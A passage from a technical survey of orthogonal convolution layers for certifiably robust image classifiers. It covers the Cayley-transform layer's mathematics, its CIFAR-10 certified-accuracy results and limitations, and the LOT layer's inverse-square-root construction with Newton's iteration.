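The algorithm computes the right-hand side. The left-hand side contains only real matrices, so the result is exactly real. The identity also shows that the layer is the exact Cayley transform of the large matrix. Because Q is block-diagonal, the result is a circular convolution, which mixes opposite edges of the image.

### The two-entry filter again

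For the filter (1, 1/2, 0, 0) on a signal of length 4 with one channel, each per-frequency matrix is a single number, and subtracting its conjugate leaves twice its imaginary part:

| Frequency u | ŵ_u | A = ŵ_u minus its conjugate | (1 − A)/(1 + A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 − 0.5i | −i | i |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 + 0.5i | i | −i |

All four results have modulus 1. The inverse transform of (1, i, 1, −i) is the real filter (1/2, −1/2, 1/2, 1/2).

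We can check orthogonality directly by comparing this filter with its wrapped shifts. Its squared length is 4 × 1/4 = 1. Its inner product with the copy shifted one step, (1/2, 1/2, −1/2, 1/2), is 1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 + 1/4 = 0. Its inner products with the copy shifted two steps, (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, −1/2), and the copy shifted three steps are also 0. The rows of the convolution's matrix are therefore perpendicular and have length 1.

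The value of the original filter's first entry, 1, does not affect the layer. In the image domain, the subtraction replaces each entry w_p with w_p − w_{−p}, where the index wraps around, so (1, 1/2, 0, 0) becomes (0, 1/2, 0, −1/2). With several channels, the c × c matrix of weights at offset p becomes W_p − W_{−p}ᵀ, and the central matrix loses only its symmetric part. A 3 × 3 kernel centred on the output pixel has 9c² weights, but the skew-symmetric kernel made from them has only (9c² − c)/2 independent numbers. For 64 channels, 36,864 weights give 18,400 independent numbers.

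Because the Cayley transform is not a projection, the orthogonal filter it returns need not resemble the original. In the example, the second entry changed sign, from 1/2 to −1/2, because the formula is approximately I − 2A for small A. This does no harm, since the original filter is used only to parameterize the orthogonal one.

Two nonzero entries became four, the most that a signal of length 4 allows. On a longer signal the filter also spreads across the whole signal, but most of it stays near the centre. With the same starting filter on a signal of 32 numbers, the weight at the centre is about 0.414, and the weights at distances 1, 2 and 3 have sizes 0.586, 0.243 and 0.101. Each further step multiplies the size by 0.414. Multiplying the starting filter by 10 raises this factor to 0.905, so larger starting weights produce a wider filter.

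### The scale of the weights

Apart from their effect on the spread, very small weights make the layer almost the identity, and very large ones put it in the slow region near −1. Multiplying the example filter by s gives the eigenvalue at frequency 1 an angle of 2·arctan(s), which is 11° for s = 0.1, 90° for s = 1 and 169° for s = 10.

Trockman and Kolter therefore gave the scale a parameter of its own. They write the weights as

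W = g · V/‖V‖

where V is an unconstrained array of the same shape as W, ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and g is a single learned number. Doubling V now changes nothing. The optimizer can adjust g to move the whole layer towards or away from the identity, and V to change the pattern of the filter, where previously one gradient step on W altered both. This does not remove the slow region, since a large g still leads into it, but training can leave by changing one number.

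### Unequal numbers of channels

The Cayley transform needs a square matrix, but most networks change the number of channels between layers. When a layer has more outputs than inputs, one can pad each per-frequency matrix with zero columns until it is square, apply the transform, and keep only the columns that correspond to actual input channels. The result is semi-orthogonal because the columns of a unitary matrix are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. If there are more inputs than outputs, the same procedure works on the conjugate transpose.

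Padding wastes work. A layer with 3 inputs and 64 outputs would invert a 64 × 64 matrix at every frequency in order to keep 3 columns. Block elimination gives these columns directly. Split the tall matrix Ŵ into its top c_in rows, T, and the remaining rows, B. The padded matrix has zeros to the right of T and B, so subtracting its conjugate transpose gives

A = [ T − T*, −B* ; B, 0 ]

where the semicolon separates the two rows of blocks. Since Q = 2(I + A)⁻¹ − I, only the first c_in columns of (I + A)⁻¹ are needed. Call their upper part X and their lower part Y. They satisfy two equations:

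- (I + T − T*)X − B*Y = I
- BX + Y = 0

The second gives Y = −BX. Substituting this into the first gives (I + T − T* + B*B)X = I. With M = T − T* + B*B, the required columns of Q are

(I − M)(I + M)⁻¹ on top, and −2B(I + M)⁻¹ below

The only inverse has order c_in, the smaller of the two channel numbers. The matrix I + M is the Schur complement of I + A, which is the matrix that remains after eliminating a block of unknowns. Like I + A, it has no singular value below 1, because the real part of x*(I + M)x is ‖x‖² + ‖Bx‖².

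In the smallest case, with one input, two outputs and real weights T and B, the difference T − T* is zero, so the value of T again has no effect, and M = B². The two output weights are (1 − B²)/(1 + B²) and −2B/(1 + B²). For B = 1/2 they are 0.6 and −0.8, whose squares add up to 1.

Kume and Yamada derived the same Schur-complement form for general optimization over matrices with orthonormal columns. They proved that it can approximate any such real matrix arbitrarily closely if the matrix has fewer columns than rows. With the Schur complement, the extra channels never enter the inverse, so part of a later criticism applies only to the padded version. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) counts the Cayley layer among methods that handle unequal channel numbers by inefficient padding or by dropping channels.

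### Stride

Networks use convolutions with stride 2 to shrink the image as they go deeper. The Cayley layer treats each frequency separately, but skipping every second output position mixes frequencies. In one dimension, keeping every second entry of a signal y of length n gives a shorter signal whose coefficient at frequency u is (ŷ_u + ŷ_{u+n/2})/2. Each output frequency then depends on two input frequencies, or four for an image, so orthogonality at each input frequency does not guarantee that the strided convolution is orthogonal.

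Trockman and Kolter emulate stride by first moving pixels into channels. Each 2 × 2 block of pixels becomes one position with four times as many channels, so a c × n × n input becomes 4c × n/2 × n/2. This step only rearranges the values, so it preserves length exactly. They then apply an ordinary Cayley layer with stride 1. The rearrangement comes from *i-RevNet* (2018), an invertible network design that uses it to lower image resolution without losing information.

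In one dimension it is easy to see that this covers every convolution with stride 2. Such a convolution computes y_j = Σ_p w_p·x_{2j−p}. Let e_j = x_{2j} hold the even entries and o_j = x_{2j+1} the odd ones. Separating even and odd values of p gives

y_j = Σ_q w_{2q}·e_{j−q} + Σ_q w_{2q+1}·o_{j−q−1}

This is a stride-1 convolution on two channels, each with about half of the original filter. Li and colleagues had used the same equivalence for BCOP.

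The rearrangement changes which kind of semi-orthogonality the layer has. A layer that goes from 64 to 128 channels with stride 2 becomes one that goes from 256 to 128. With fewer outputs than inputs, it preserves gradients but discards part of the signal. To keep the whole signal, the network would have to quadruple its channels every time it halves the image's height and width.

The 2025 paper on adaptive orthogonal convolution objects that emulating stride s requires s² times as many parameters as a native strided layer and s⁶ times the running time, which would be 64 times for stride 2. The running-time figure follows from cubic growth if both sides of the matrix grow by a factor of s². In a Cayley layer, however, only the input side grows, and the inverse has the order of the smaller side. Stride 2 also leaves a quarter as many frequencies. For the layer from 64 to 128 channels, the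 order of the inverse rises from 64 to 128, so each inverse takes about eight times the work and the total roughly doubles. *LOT* (Xu, Li and Li, 2022) kept the same rearrangement.

According to the same 2025 comparison, the Cayley layer's code does not support grouped convolutions, in which each output channel uses only some of the input channels, or dilated convolutions, which leave gaps between the pixels a filter reads. The lack of support for groups is a limit of the software more than of the mathematics, since one could apply the transform to each group separately.

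### The missing eigenvalue

The layer cannot represent a unitary per-frequency matrix with an eigenvalue of exactly −1. How much this restricts the layer depends on whether the matrix is complex or real.

At most frequencies the matrices are complex, and excluding those with an eigenvalue of −1 matters little. Rotating each such eigenvalue by an arbitrarily small angle gives a matrix that the Cayley transform can produce. Training can therefore get arbitrarily close to any unitary matrix, although it approaches the excluded ones slowly.

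The Cayley transform is more restricted for real matrices. For a real skew-symmetric A, the matrix I − A is the transpose of I + A, so the two have the same determinant and Q always has determinant +1. Gallier points out that the formula therefore cannot produce any orthogonal matrix with determinant −1. It cannot approach one as a limit either, because the determinant is continuous. The matrix that swaps two channels is a simple example of an unreachable matrix.

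On an n × n image with n even, exactly four frequencies have real matrices: those with 0 or n/2 cycles in each direction, where every factor in the Fourier transform is 1 or −1. The Cayley transform cannot reach half of all orthogonal matrices at these four frequencies. For a 32 × 32 image, that leaves 1,020 other frequencies, where the only matrices it cannot produce are ones that training can still approach.

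The standard remedy is to multiply Q by a diagonal matrix D whose diagonal entries are 1 or −1. Gallier proves that every real orthogonal matrix U equals D(I − S)(I + S)⁻¹ for some such D and some skew-symmetric S. D must be chosen so that DU does not have the eigenvalue −1, which means that I + DU is invertible. Since D(I + DU) = D + U, this is equivalent to D + U being invertible.

*A Constructive Cayley Representation of Orthogonal Matrices and Applications to Optimization* (Biborski, 2026) turns the existence proof into an algorithm. It runs Gaussian elimination on D + U and chooses each sign in D when it reaches the corresponding diagonal entry, adding 1 if the entry is nonnegative and −1 if it is negative. Each resulting entry has absolute value at least 1, so the determinant, which is their product, does too. The procedure takes time proportional to n³ for an n × n matrix.

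These signs do not guarantee a small S. Biborski's bound on the eigenvalues of S is 1 + 2ⁿ, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for 64 channels, which is too large to keep training out of the slow region. Helfrich and colleagues cite a theorem that there is always a D that keeps every entry of S between −1 and 1. According to Biborski, nobody has yet found a way to compute such a D in time proportional to n³.

Gradient descent cannot choose the signs either, because each can only be 1 or −1. Helfrich and colleagues fixed D before training and tuned the number of −1s for each task. When a recurrent network had to reproduce ten symbols after a long delay, it did best with half of the entries set to −1, which initially spread the eigenvalues evenly around the unit circle. *Complex Unitary Recurrent Neural Networks using Scaled Cayley Transform* (Maduranga, Helfrich and Ye, 2018) removed this tuning by replacing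 the signs with complex numbers of modulus 1, whose angles gradient descent can adjust. The resulting networks did as well as the earlier ones or better. This change would not help a real convolution at its four real frequencies, where a diagonal entry of modulus 1 can only be 1 or −1.

Trockman and Kolter considered the fixed diagonal of signs for their convolutions and found that it did not help. One reason may be that the same D multiplies the matrices at all frequencies, so the four real determinants are either all +1 or all −1, only two of the sixteen possible combinations. The layer still cannot represent the two-channel BCOP piece that swaps the channels only at the highest frequency, because that piece has determinant −1 there and +1 at frequency 0.

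Another possible reason is that the loss matters less in a convolutional network than in a recurrent one. A recurrent network applies the same matrix hundreds or thousands of times, so the matrix's eigenvalues largely determine what information the network can retain, whereas a convolutional network applies each matrix once and follows it with other trained layers. Spare channels also help, because two copies of an unreachable layer, side by side on separate channels, have determinant +1 at every real frequency, and training can approach the pair. Li and colleagues used a similar doubling of channels to connect the separate regions of BCOP.

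There are far fewer regions when filters may fill the whole signal. Li and colleagues proved that one-dimensional orthogonal convolutions with two-entry filters and 64 channels form 130 separate regions. With no limit on filter length and a signal of even length, there are only four, one for each pair of determinants at the two real frequencies. Because the Cayley layer does not keep its kernels small, it has fewer barriers between one orthogonal convolution and another.

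The slow region near −1 may be a problem even where the missing matrices do not matter. *Adaptive Localized Cayley Parametrization for Optimization over Stiefel Manifold* (2023) describes the missing matrices as points at infinity in the space of skew-symmetric matrices, and warns that optimization works less well when the best solution lies near them. The paper's method uses Q = S(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ with an orthogonal matrix S, and changes S whenever A becomes too large. This brings A back towards zero, where Q responds more strongly to changes in A. Trockman and Kolter's layer fixes S at the identity throughout training.

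### Measured orthogonality

In exact arithmetic, a Cayley layer with equal numbers of input and output channels preserves the length of every input. On a computer, the Fourier transforms and the linear solve introduce rounding errors. Trockman and Kolter measured the ratio of output length to input length in 32-bit arithmetic and found values between 0.99999 and 1.00001, even for large convolutions.

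Such errors hardly affect a certificate. If each of 20 layers stretched its input by a factor of 1.00001, the whole network would stretch it by about 1.0002, and a certified radius of 0.141 would be too large by about 0.00003. Ratios measured on particular inputs do not by themselves bound the largest stretch over all inputs, but rounding is the only source of error in this construction, and the singular values of I + A limit how much the solve can magnify it. A method that stops an iteration or a series early also has a truncation error, which it must bound separately for its certificate to be valid.

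## 2021: certified accuracy of Cayley networks on CIFAR-10

Orthogonality up to rounding error makes a certificate valid, but it does not determine how many images a trained network can certify. Trockman and Kolter measured this on CIFAR-10, mainly by training the same small network with several kinds of convolution. The Cayley layer performed best, less than one percentage point ahead of BCOP, and they came to doubt that orthogonality explained the good results.

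### The network and its training

The network is KWLarge, named after Zico Kolter and Eric Wong, who had used it in earlier work on certificates. It has four convolutional layers with 32, 32, 64 and 64 channels, followed by three fully connected layers, for a total of about 2.5 million parameters by Li and colleagues' count. In 2018, Wong and colleagues used this architecture with a different method to certify 50.60% of the CIFAR-10 test images at radius 36/255. Li and colleagues raised the figure to 58.26% with BCOP a year later.

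Trockman and Kolter trained with MaxMin activations, random crops and flips, and the hinge loss with a target radius of 0.5. For each type of convolution, they tried five learning rates, from 0.00001 to 0.1, and kept the one with the best test accuracy. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs. Only the Cayley and BCOP convolutions are orthogonal by construction. The last column gives accuracy under AutoAttack, a suite of strong attacks that search for a harmful perturbation within the same radius.

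| Convolution | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified at 36/255 (%) | Under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 75.33 ± 0.41 | 59.16 ± 0.36 | 65.13 ± 0.48 |
| BCOP | 75.11 ± 0.37 | 58.29 ± 0.19 | 64.62 ± 0.31 |
| Reshaped kernel, Björck's iteration | 74.47 ± 0.28 | 57.50 ± 0.17 | 66.10 ± 0.26 |
| Reshaped kernel, Cayley transform | 73.92 ± 0.27 | 57.48 ± 0.34 | 65.95 ± 0.25 |
| Spectral normalization | 71.69 ± 0.34 | 55.71 ± 0.57 | 62.92 ± 0.16 |
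| Singular value clipping | 72.43 ± 0.84 | 52.11 ± 0.90 | 64.27 ± 0.67 |
| Cayley, Lipschitz bound 0.85 | 74.35 ± 0.33 | 59.99 ± 0.40 | 65.00 ± 0.58 |

The Cayley layer's certified accuracy is 0.87 points higher than BCOP's, a difference of 87 of the 10,000 test photographs. With five runs each, the standard error of that difference is about 0.18, so it is unlikely to come from random variation between runs. The clean accuracy is 0.22 points higher, which is less than either method's standard deviation and could easily be chance. Trockman and Kolter called a layer meaningfully better only if it improved both numbers, because a layer that improves only one may be trading one kind of accuracy for the other. By that rule, the Cayley layer only narrowly beats BCOP. Its leads over spectral normalization, 3.64 points clean and 3.45 certified, are much larger than the variation between runs.

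The training procedure affected clean accuracy more than the choice between the two orthogonal layers did. Li and colleagues had reported 72.16% for BCOP on this architecture, and Trockman and Kolter got 75.11% with the same layer after changing the learning-rate schedule and other parts of the training. Certified accuracy rose only from 58.26% to 58.29%.

The two networks also differed in their fully connected layers, where the Cayley network used the Cayley transform and the BCOP network used Björck's iteration. To test whether this mattered, Trockman and Kolter trained a network with BCOP convolutions and Cayley fully connected layers. It reached 74.35% clean and 57.94% certified accuracy, both lower than ordinary BCOP, so the fully connected layers do not explain the Cayley network's lead.

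### Lowering the bound to 0.85

A reshaped-kernel layer usually has singular values below 1, so the slope of its network can be below the Lipschitz bound of 1. Trockman and Kolter estimated the slope near test images at about 0.67 for the reshaped-kernel networks and 0.74 for Cayley and BCOP. The methods therefore differed in slope as well as orthogonality. Trockman and Kolter varied the bound to see how much the slope mattered. Multiplying each of a network's m layers by L^(1/m) gives the network a Lipschitz bound of L.

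At L = 0.85, the Cayley network had about the same clean accuracy as the reshaped-kernel network with Björck's iteration (74.35% against 74.47%). It certified 59.99% of the test images, 2.5 points more than the reshaped-kernel network and 0.8 points more than the Cayley network at L = 1.

Lowering the Lipschitz bound L to 0.85 has to take effect through training, since rescaling all the scores of a trained network leaves its certified radii unchanged. MaxMin gives the same result whether one multiplies by a positive number before or after it, and the biases can adjust freely, so a network with bound 0.85 is 0.85 times a 1-Lipschitz network. If the target margin in the hinge loss is still 0.71, the underlying 1-Lipschitz network needs a margin of 0.71/0.85, or about 0.83, which raises the corresponding certified radius from 0.5 to 0.59. The shift in both accuracies suggests that the target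 margin did stay fixed, because shrinking it along with L would have cancelled the effect. If so, lowering L is another way to raise the target radius, which sacrifices some clean accuracy to certify more images.

Trockman and Kolter also scaled the bounds of BCOP and the two reshaped-kernel methods, and were surprised by how similar the four methods became. They conjectured that control over the Lipschitz constant may help the trade-off more than orthogonality itself does. An orthogonal layer has exactly the constant assigned to it, so changing L has a predictable effect, whereas a reshaped-kernel layer's constant is below its bound by an unknown amount.

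The table gives some support to this doubt. BCOP's certified accuracy is 0.79 points above that of the better reshaped-kernel method and 0.87 points below that of the Cayley layer, the other orthogonal layer, so the gap between the two orthogonal layers is slightly larger. But the 2.5-point lead at equal clean accuracy favours the Cayley layer. Trockman and Kolter published the scaled results for the other methods only as curves, which makes small differences hard to judge.

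The Cayley network had higher certified accuracy, but the reshaped-kernel networks did best under AutoAttack, at about 66%, which adds to the uncertainty. The true robust accuracy of the Cayley network lies between 59.16% and 65.13%, and that of the Björck reshaped-kernel network between 57.50% and 66.10%. These ranges overlap almost entirely, so the experiment doesn't show which network is more robust.

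### Normalized inputs

Most image classifiers first normalize their inputs by subtracting each colour channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which is about 0.24 on CIFAR-10 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. With normalization, the Cayley version of KWLarge reached 79.87% clean accuracy, 4.5 points higher than without it, but its certified accuracy fell by 20.5 points to 38.67%.

Certified accuracy falls because dividing by 0.24 multiplies the difference between any two images by about 4.1, which raises the network's Lipschitz bound to 4.1. Certifying an image at 36/255 then requires a margin of √2 × 4.1 × 0.141, or about 0.82, up from 0.20.

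The gain in clean accuracy has the same explanation as the 0.85 experiment, in the opposite direction. Subtracting a mean only adds a constant to the output of a circular convolution, which the bias can absorb. A network with normalized inputs is therefore roughly a 1-Lipschitz network with its output multiplied by 4.1. An image can then meet a loss margin of 0.71 with a certified radius of only 0.12, which is below the 0.141 used in the test. Training therefore does less to separate the classes widely, and the network can fit difficult images more easily.

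Every other type of convolution showed the same pattern. BCOP reached 80.14% clean and 36.92% certified accuracy, and the Björck reshaped-kernel method reached 79.65% and 34.67%. Scaling the normalized Cayley network by 0.85 brought its certified accuracy back to 41.97% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.3 points. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell much less than certified accuracy, from 65.13% to 62.02%. Much of the 20-point drop in certified accuracy may therefore reflect a weaker certificate more than a less robust network, although the attacks cannot confirm this.

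### Wider networks

The best certified result, 61.13%, came from a version of KWLarge with kernels of size 5 and three times as many channels. A larger kernel adds no computation to a Cayley layer, because the algorithm pads every kernel to the size of the image. Kernels of size 7 and 9 gave slightly worse results.

The Cayley network's lead over BCOP at this width is uncertain, at either 0.6 or 1.4 points. Trockman and Kolter report 60.55% for BCOP in their text but 59.69% in their runtime table, where no BCOP entry is 60.55%. Different kernel sizes might explain the two BCOP figures, but the Cayley figure is 61.13% in both places. The table also doesn't include the spread between runs.

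Doubling the Cayley network's width raised its certified accuracy from 59.51% to 60.86%, which was most of the benefit from widening. Certified accuracy was 60.37% at six times the original width and 61.03% at eight times. Clean accuracy reached 78.28% at the largest width. Trockman and Kolter note that the wider networks may have needed more than 100 epochs, or passes through the training data.

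*A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021) independently confirmed the certified figure. Averaged over three new trainings, the triple-width network reached certified accuracy of 61.4% at 36/255, 46.4% at 72/255 and 32.1% at 108/255. Its clean accuracy was 74.6%, more than two points below the original 76.94%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the same design reached 43.3% clean accuracy and 29.2% certified accuracy at 36/255.

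### Residual networks under attack

Trockman and Kolter could not improve certified accuracy with residual networks, possibly because the weighted average in the residual connections can shorten gradients. They instead tested these networks under adversarial attack, with normalized inputs.

In ResNet9, a small residual network, Cayley layers gave 81.70% clean accuracy and 71.17% under AutoAttack at a radius of 36/255. BCOP gave 80.72% and 70.50%, and the Björck reshaped-kernel method 80.06% and 71.01%. The Cayley layers' lead over the Björck method under attack is within the spread of three runs. In the wider WideResNet10-10, Cayley layers reached 82.99% clean accuracy and 73.16% under attack, the best of the four types tested. Trockman and Kolter also cite a network with ordinary convolutions, adversarial training and extra unlabelled data that kept 72.91% accuracy under attack at a radius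 of 0.5, about three and a half times as large.

A stronger attack can lower these figures, so they are not certificates. Projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps towards higher loss while staying within the allowed radius, left the ResNet9 with 73.77% accuracy. AutoAttack, which is stronger, lowered this to 71.17%, so projected gradient descent had failed to find a successful perturbation on at least 2.6% of the images.

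Accuracy under attack also differed little between constrained and unconstrained convolutions. Trockman and Kolter trained a ResNet9 with ordinary circular convolutions, without limiting their Lipschitz constants, and kept only its fully connected layer orthogonal. It reached 89.22% clean accuracy and 68.20% under AutoAttack, the latter three points below the Cayley version.

### Depth, data and the doubt about orthogonality

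KWLarge is too shallow to be a good test of the expected benefit of orthogonality. If each convolution shortened the gradient by a tenth, the gradient would keep 66% of its length after KWLarge's four convolutions, compared with 12% after twenty. Trockman and Kolter acknowledged that the advantage might appear only in deeper networks.

Their one experiment outside CIFAR-10 showed a clearer advantage for orthogonality. They repeated the Wasserstein distance task of Li and colleagues, in which higher estimates are better and a network does best if its slope is 1 almost everywhere. The Cayley layer reached 10.72, BCOP 10.08, the reshaped-kernel method 9.18 and spectral normalization 7.50. These are the best values from a few runs each, so the spread is unknown, but the reshaped-kernel result is 14% lower than the Cayley layer's. A classifier needs a steep slope only where it has to separate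 classes, which may be why the same layers had closer results on CIFAR-10.

Choosing the learning rates by test accuracy is a smaller weakness, because it lets the test set influence the result. A separate validation set would have avoided this. The bias is probably small, since every method had the same five candidates, spaced a factor of ten apart, but the lead over BCOP is also small, at 0.87 points.

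Much larger networks have since given similar results. *LipNeXt* (2026) lists several types of layer in networks of about 60 to 80 million parameters, trained with additional computer-generated images. Certified accuracy at 36/255 is 77.7% with Cayley layers, 78.3% with BRO, a later orthogonal layer, and 78.1% with non-orthogonal layers whose Lipschitz constants are limited by a penalty in the loss. This agrees with Trockman and Kolter's suspicion that controlling the constant matters more than orthogonality, although the networks also differ in size. The Cayley layer gained more than 16 points over its 2021 result from the larger network, the extra data and other changes in training. The highest figures in the comparison are 73.2% without generated images and 81.7% with them, both from an architecture that uses no Fourier transform.

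## 2022: LOT replaces the Cayley transform with an inverse square root

The Cayley layer cannot produce per-frequency matrices with the eigenvalue −1, and it learns slowly near them. At the NeurIPS conference in 2022, Xu and colleagues presented a layer that can produce every unitary matrix. LOT, short for layer-wise orthogonal training, keeps the Fourier transforms and still treats each frequency separately. At each frequency it replaces the Cayley transform with the polar factor

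W = (VV*)^(−1/2) V

where V is the per-frequency matrix of an unconstrained kernel. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Controllable Orthogonalization in Training DNNs*, had already used this formula on ordinary weight matrices. For convolutions they applied it to the reshaped kernel, which does not make the convolution itself orthogonal. Applying it at every frequency does.

### The polar factor

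If V is invertible, VV* equals its own conjugate transpose and has only positive eigenvalues. It therefore has an inverse square root S with the same two properties, which satisfies S² = (VV*)⁻¹ and commutes with VV*. Then

WW* = S·VV*·S = S²·VV* = I

Since W is square, it is unitary.

If V has the singular value decomposition PΣR*, with P and R unitary and Σ diagonal, then VV* = PΣ²P* and S = PΣ⁻¹P*, so W = PR*. The polar factor W keeps the singular vectors of V and sets every singular value to 1, whereas the clipping of Sedghi and colleagues only lowers the large ones.

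The inverse square root has two properties that the Cayley transform lacks. Multiplying V by a positive number α multiplies S by 1/α, so W stays the same. If V is already unitary, then VV* = I and W = V.

Huang and colleagues derive the formula by finding the orthogonal matrix W with the smallest sum of squared differences from V. The normalized Fourier transform preserves lengths, so with equal numbers of input and output channels, LOT returns the orthogonal circular convolution closest to the original kernel by the same measure.

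For the filter (1, 1/2, 0, 0) on a signal of length 4, each per-frequency matrix is a single number v, and its polar factor is v/|v|:

| Frequency u | ŵ_u | LOT | Cayley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 − 0.5i | 0.894 − 0.447i | i |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 + 0.5i | 0.894 + 0.447i | −i |

Transforming back gives the filter (0.947, 0.224, 0.053, −0.224). Its squared entries sum to 1, and it is perpendicular to its wrapped shifts. Its distance from the original filter is 0.36, compared with 1.32 for the Cayley result (1/2, −1/2, 1/2, 1/2). Multiplying the original filter by 10 would change the Cayley filter but not the LOT filter.

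Xu and colleagues prove that the frequency-by-frequency result equals the polar factor of the large real matrix, so the output is real, as in the Cayley layer.

LOT needs no padding when the numbers of input and output channels differ. With fewer outputs than inputs, VV* is normally still invertible, and WW* = I. With more outputs than inputs, VV* has some zero eigenvalues, so its inverse square root does not exist. The iteration described next still works because it acts only on the nonzero singular values of V, and it gives W*W = I. Huang and colleagues had observed this for ordinary matrices.

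### Newton's iteration

Huang and colleagues avoided computing the inverse square root from the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of VV* because this method is slow on graphics processors and its gradient contains factors 1/(λ_i − λ_j), where the λs are the eigenvalues. These factors become infinite when two eigenvalues are equal, and all the eigenvalues of VV* equal 1 when V is unitary.

Newton's iteration uses only matrix multiplications. Xu and colleagues set A = VV*, start from Y₀ = A and Z₀ = I, and repeat

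Y_{k+1} = ½ Y_k (3I − Z_k Y_k)

Z_{k+1} = ½ (3I − Z_k Y_k) Z_k

Z approaches A^(−1/2) if every eigenvalue of A lies strictly between 0 and 2. After ten steps, the layer uses Z₁₀V to approximate W.

To keep the eigenvalues in that range, LOT first divides V by √‖VV*‖, where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. If V has singular values s₁, …, s_c, this divisor is (s₁⁴ + … + s_c⁴)^(1/4), which is at least as large as the largest of them, so no singular value exceeds 1 after the division. LOT uses a different divisor at each frequency, but this doesn't affect the result because multiplying a matrix by a positive number doesn't change its polar factor. In a layer with one channel, the rescaling alone gives v/|v|.

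The rescaling also comes from Huang and colleagues, who preferred it to dividing by ‖V‖ because it makes the starting singular values larger. If c singular values are equal, they start at c^(−1/4) instead of c^(−1/2). For 64 channels this is 0.354 instead of 0.125, which reduces the steps needed to pass 0.9999 from nine to six.

The matrices Y_k and Z_k have the same eigenvectors as A, so one can follow each singular value separately. Let s be a singular value of the rescaled V, and let y_k and z_k be the corresponding eigenvalues of Y_k and Z_k. At the start, y₀ = s² and z₀ = 1, and the updates preserve the relation y_k = z_k s². The singular value of Z_kV is x_k = z_k s. Multiplying the update for z_k by s gives

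x_{k+1} = x_k (3 − x_k²)/2, with x₀ = s

Xu and colleagues use this map in a lemma of their error analysis. Björck's iteration applies the same map. Both iterations leave the singular vectors unchanged, so they produce the same sequence of matrices in exact arithmetic, though Xu and colleagues do not make this connection. Brau and colleagues note that Björck's iteration converges quadratically. If a singular value is below 1 by a small amount e, it is below 1 by about 1.5e² after one step.

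Far from 1 the progress is much slower, because a small x grows only by a factor of about 1.5 per step:

| Starting singular value | After 5 steps | After 8 steps | After 9 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.354 | 0.9993 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 |
| 0.1 | 0.659 | 0.998 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 |
| 0.01 | 0.076 | 0.252 | 0.370 | 0.529 |
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.026 | 0.038 | 0.058 |

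A value that starts at 0.01 needs 15 steps to pass 0.9999, and each further factor of ten costs between five and six more.

On the interval from 0 to 1, the map is increasing and never exceeds 1. In exact arithmetic, stopping early therefore leaves the layer 1-Lipschitz, and the certificate is valid after any number of steps. Stopping early can, however, leave the layer non-orthogonal. An input along a direction with singular value 0.53 shrinks by nearly half in the forward pass, and the corresponding gradient shrinks by the same factor in the backward pass.

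Huang and colleagues tuned the number of steps. In ordinary classification, five steps usually worked best for networks without residual connections and two for residual networks. They suggested that enforcing orthogonality too strictly limits what a network can represent. Xu and colleagues instead aimed for full convergence.

### The error bound and the measured values

Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the largest singular value after k steps:

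‖Z_kV‖ ≤ 1 + (s_max/s_min) · q^(2^k), with q = ‖I − VV*‖

Here ‖·‖ denotes the largest singular value of a matrix, and s_max and s_min are the largest and smallest singular values of the rescaled V. The error term shrinks very fast when q is clearly below 1. If s_max is close to 1 and s_min is 0.1, then q = 0.99, and after ten steps the bound is about 1.0003. If s_min is 0.01 instead, then q = 0.9999, and the bound is about 91, or about 70 using a sharper form in the same theorem.

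A certificate based on that bound would be nearly useless, but the true limit is 1. This follows directly from the scalar map, although Xu and colleagues do not state it as a result. Their theorem also allows singular values between 1 and √2, which the map sends below 1 in one step.

They also measured the largest singular value of every LOT layer in a 20-layer network. Each value stayed below 1 throughout the iteration and was above 0.9999 after eight steps. They concluded that the network is 1-Lipschitz and that the iteration converges well.

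The measurement supports the conclusion about the Lipschitz constant but is weak evidence of convergence, because the largest singular value starts closest to 1. The rescaling makes the fourth powers of the singular values sum to 1, so the largest of c values is at least c^(−1/4). Even for 1,024 channels this is 0.177, and eight steps of the map take 0.177 past 0.9999, so the largest value would have converged whether or not the others had. Determining how close the layers were to orthogonal would require the smallest singular values, which Xu and colleagues do not report.

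### Coverage compared with SOC and the Cayley layer

The strongest competitor at the time was SOC, the skew orthogonal convolution of 2021. It forms A = V − Vᵀ, which is skew-symmetric, and computes the orthogonal matrix

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

by cutting off the series after a fixed number of terms. Xu and colleagues object that the result depends on the size of V. The series converges quickly only if A is small, so SOC scales V down, and a small A gives a matrix close to the identity. Small starting weights and penalties on large weights push in the same direction. They also object that the exponential of a real skew-symmetric matrix always has determinant +1, so SOC misses half of all orthogonal matrices.

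Xu and colleagues raise both objections against SOC, but they are also relevant to the Cayley layer. The table compares what each map can produce from an arbitrary matrix at one frequency. SOC works in the image domain, but for a circular convolution its full series is equivalent to taking a matrix exponential at every frequency.

| Map | Real orthogonal matrices | Complex unitary matrices | Effect of doubling V |
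|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | all | all | none |
| Cayley | determinant +1 and no eigenvalue −1 | no eigenvalue −1 | moves eigenvalues towards −1 |
| SOC, full series | determinant +1 | all | doubles the angle of every eigenvalue |

The objection about size applies only partly to the Cayley layer. Small weights give a matrix near the identity, but the formula has no series to cut off, so the weights don't have to stay small. For 3 × 3 kernels, SOC limits the norm of A to 2.1, which keeps every eigenvalue within about 120° of 1. The Cayley layer can reach any angle below 180°, and the separate scale g that Trockman and Kolter gave the weights lets training change their size directly.

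The size of V still affects how LOT trains. Multiplying V by 10 leaves W unchanged, but the same change in V then changes W only a tenth as much. Since the loss does not depend on the scale of V, its gradient is perpendicular to V, and a plain gradient step can only make V longer. Without a penalty on large weights, the layer therefore learns more slowly as training goes on.

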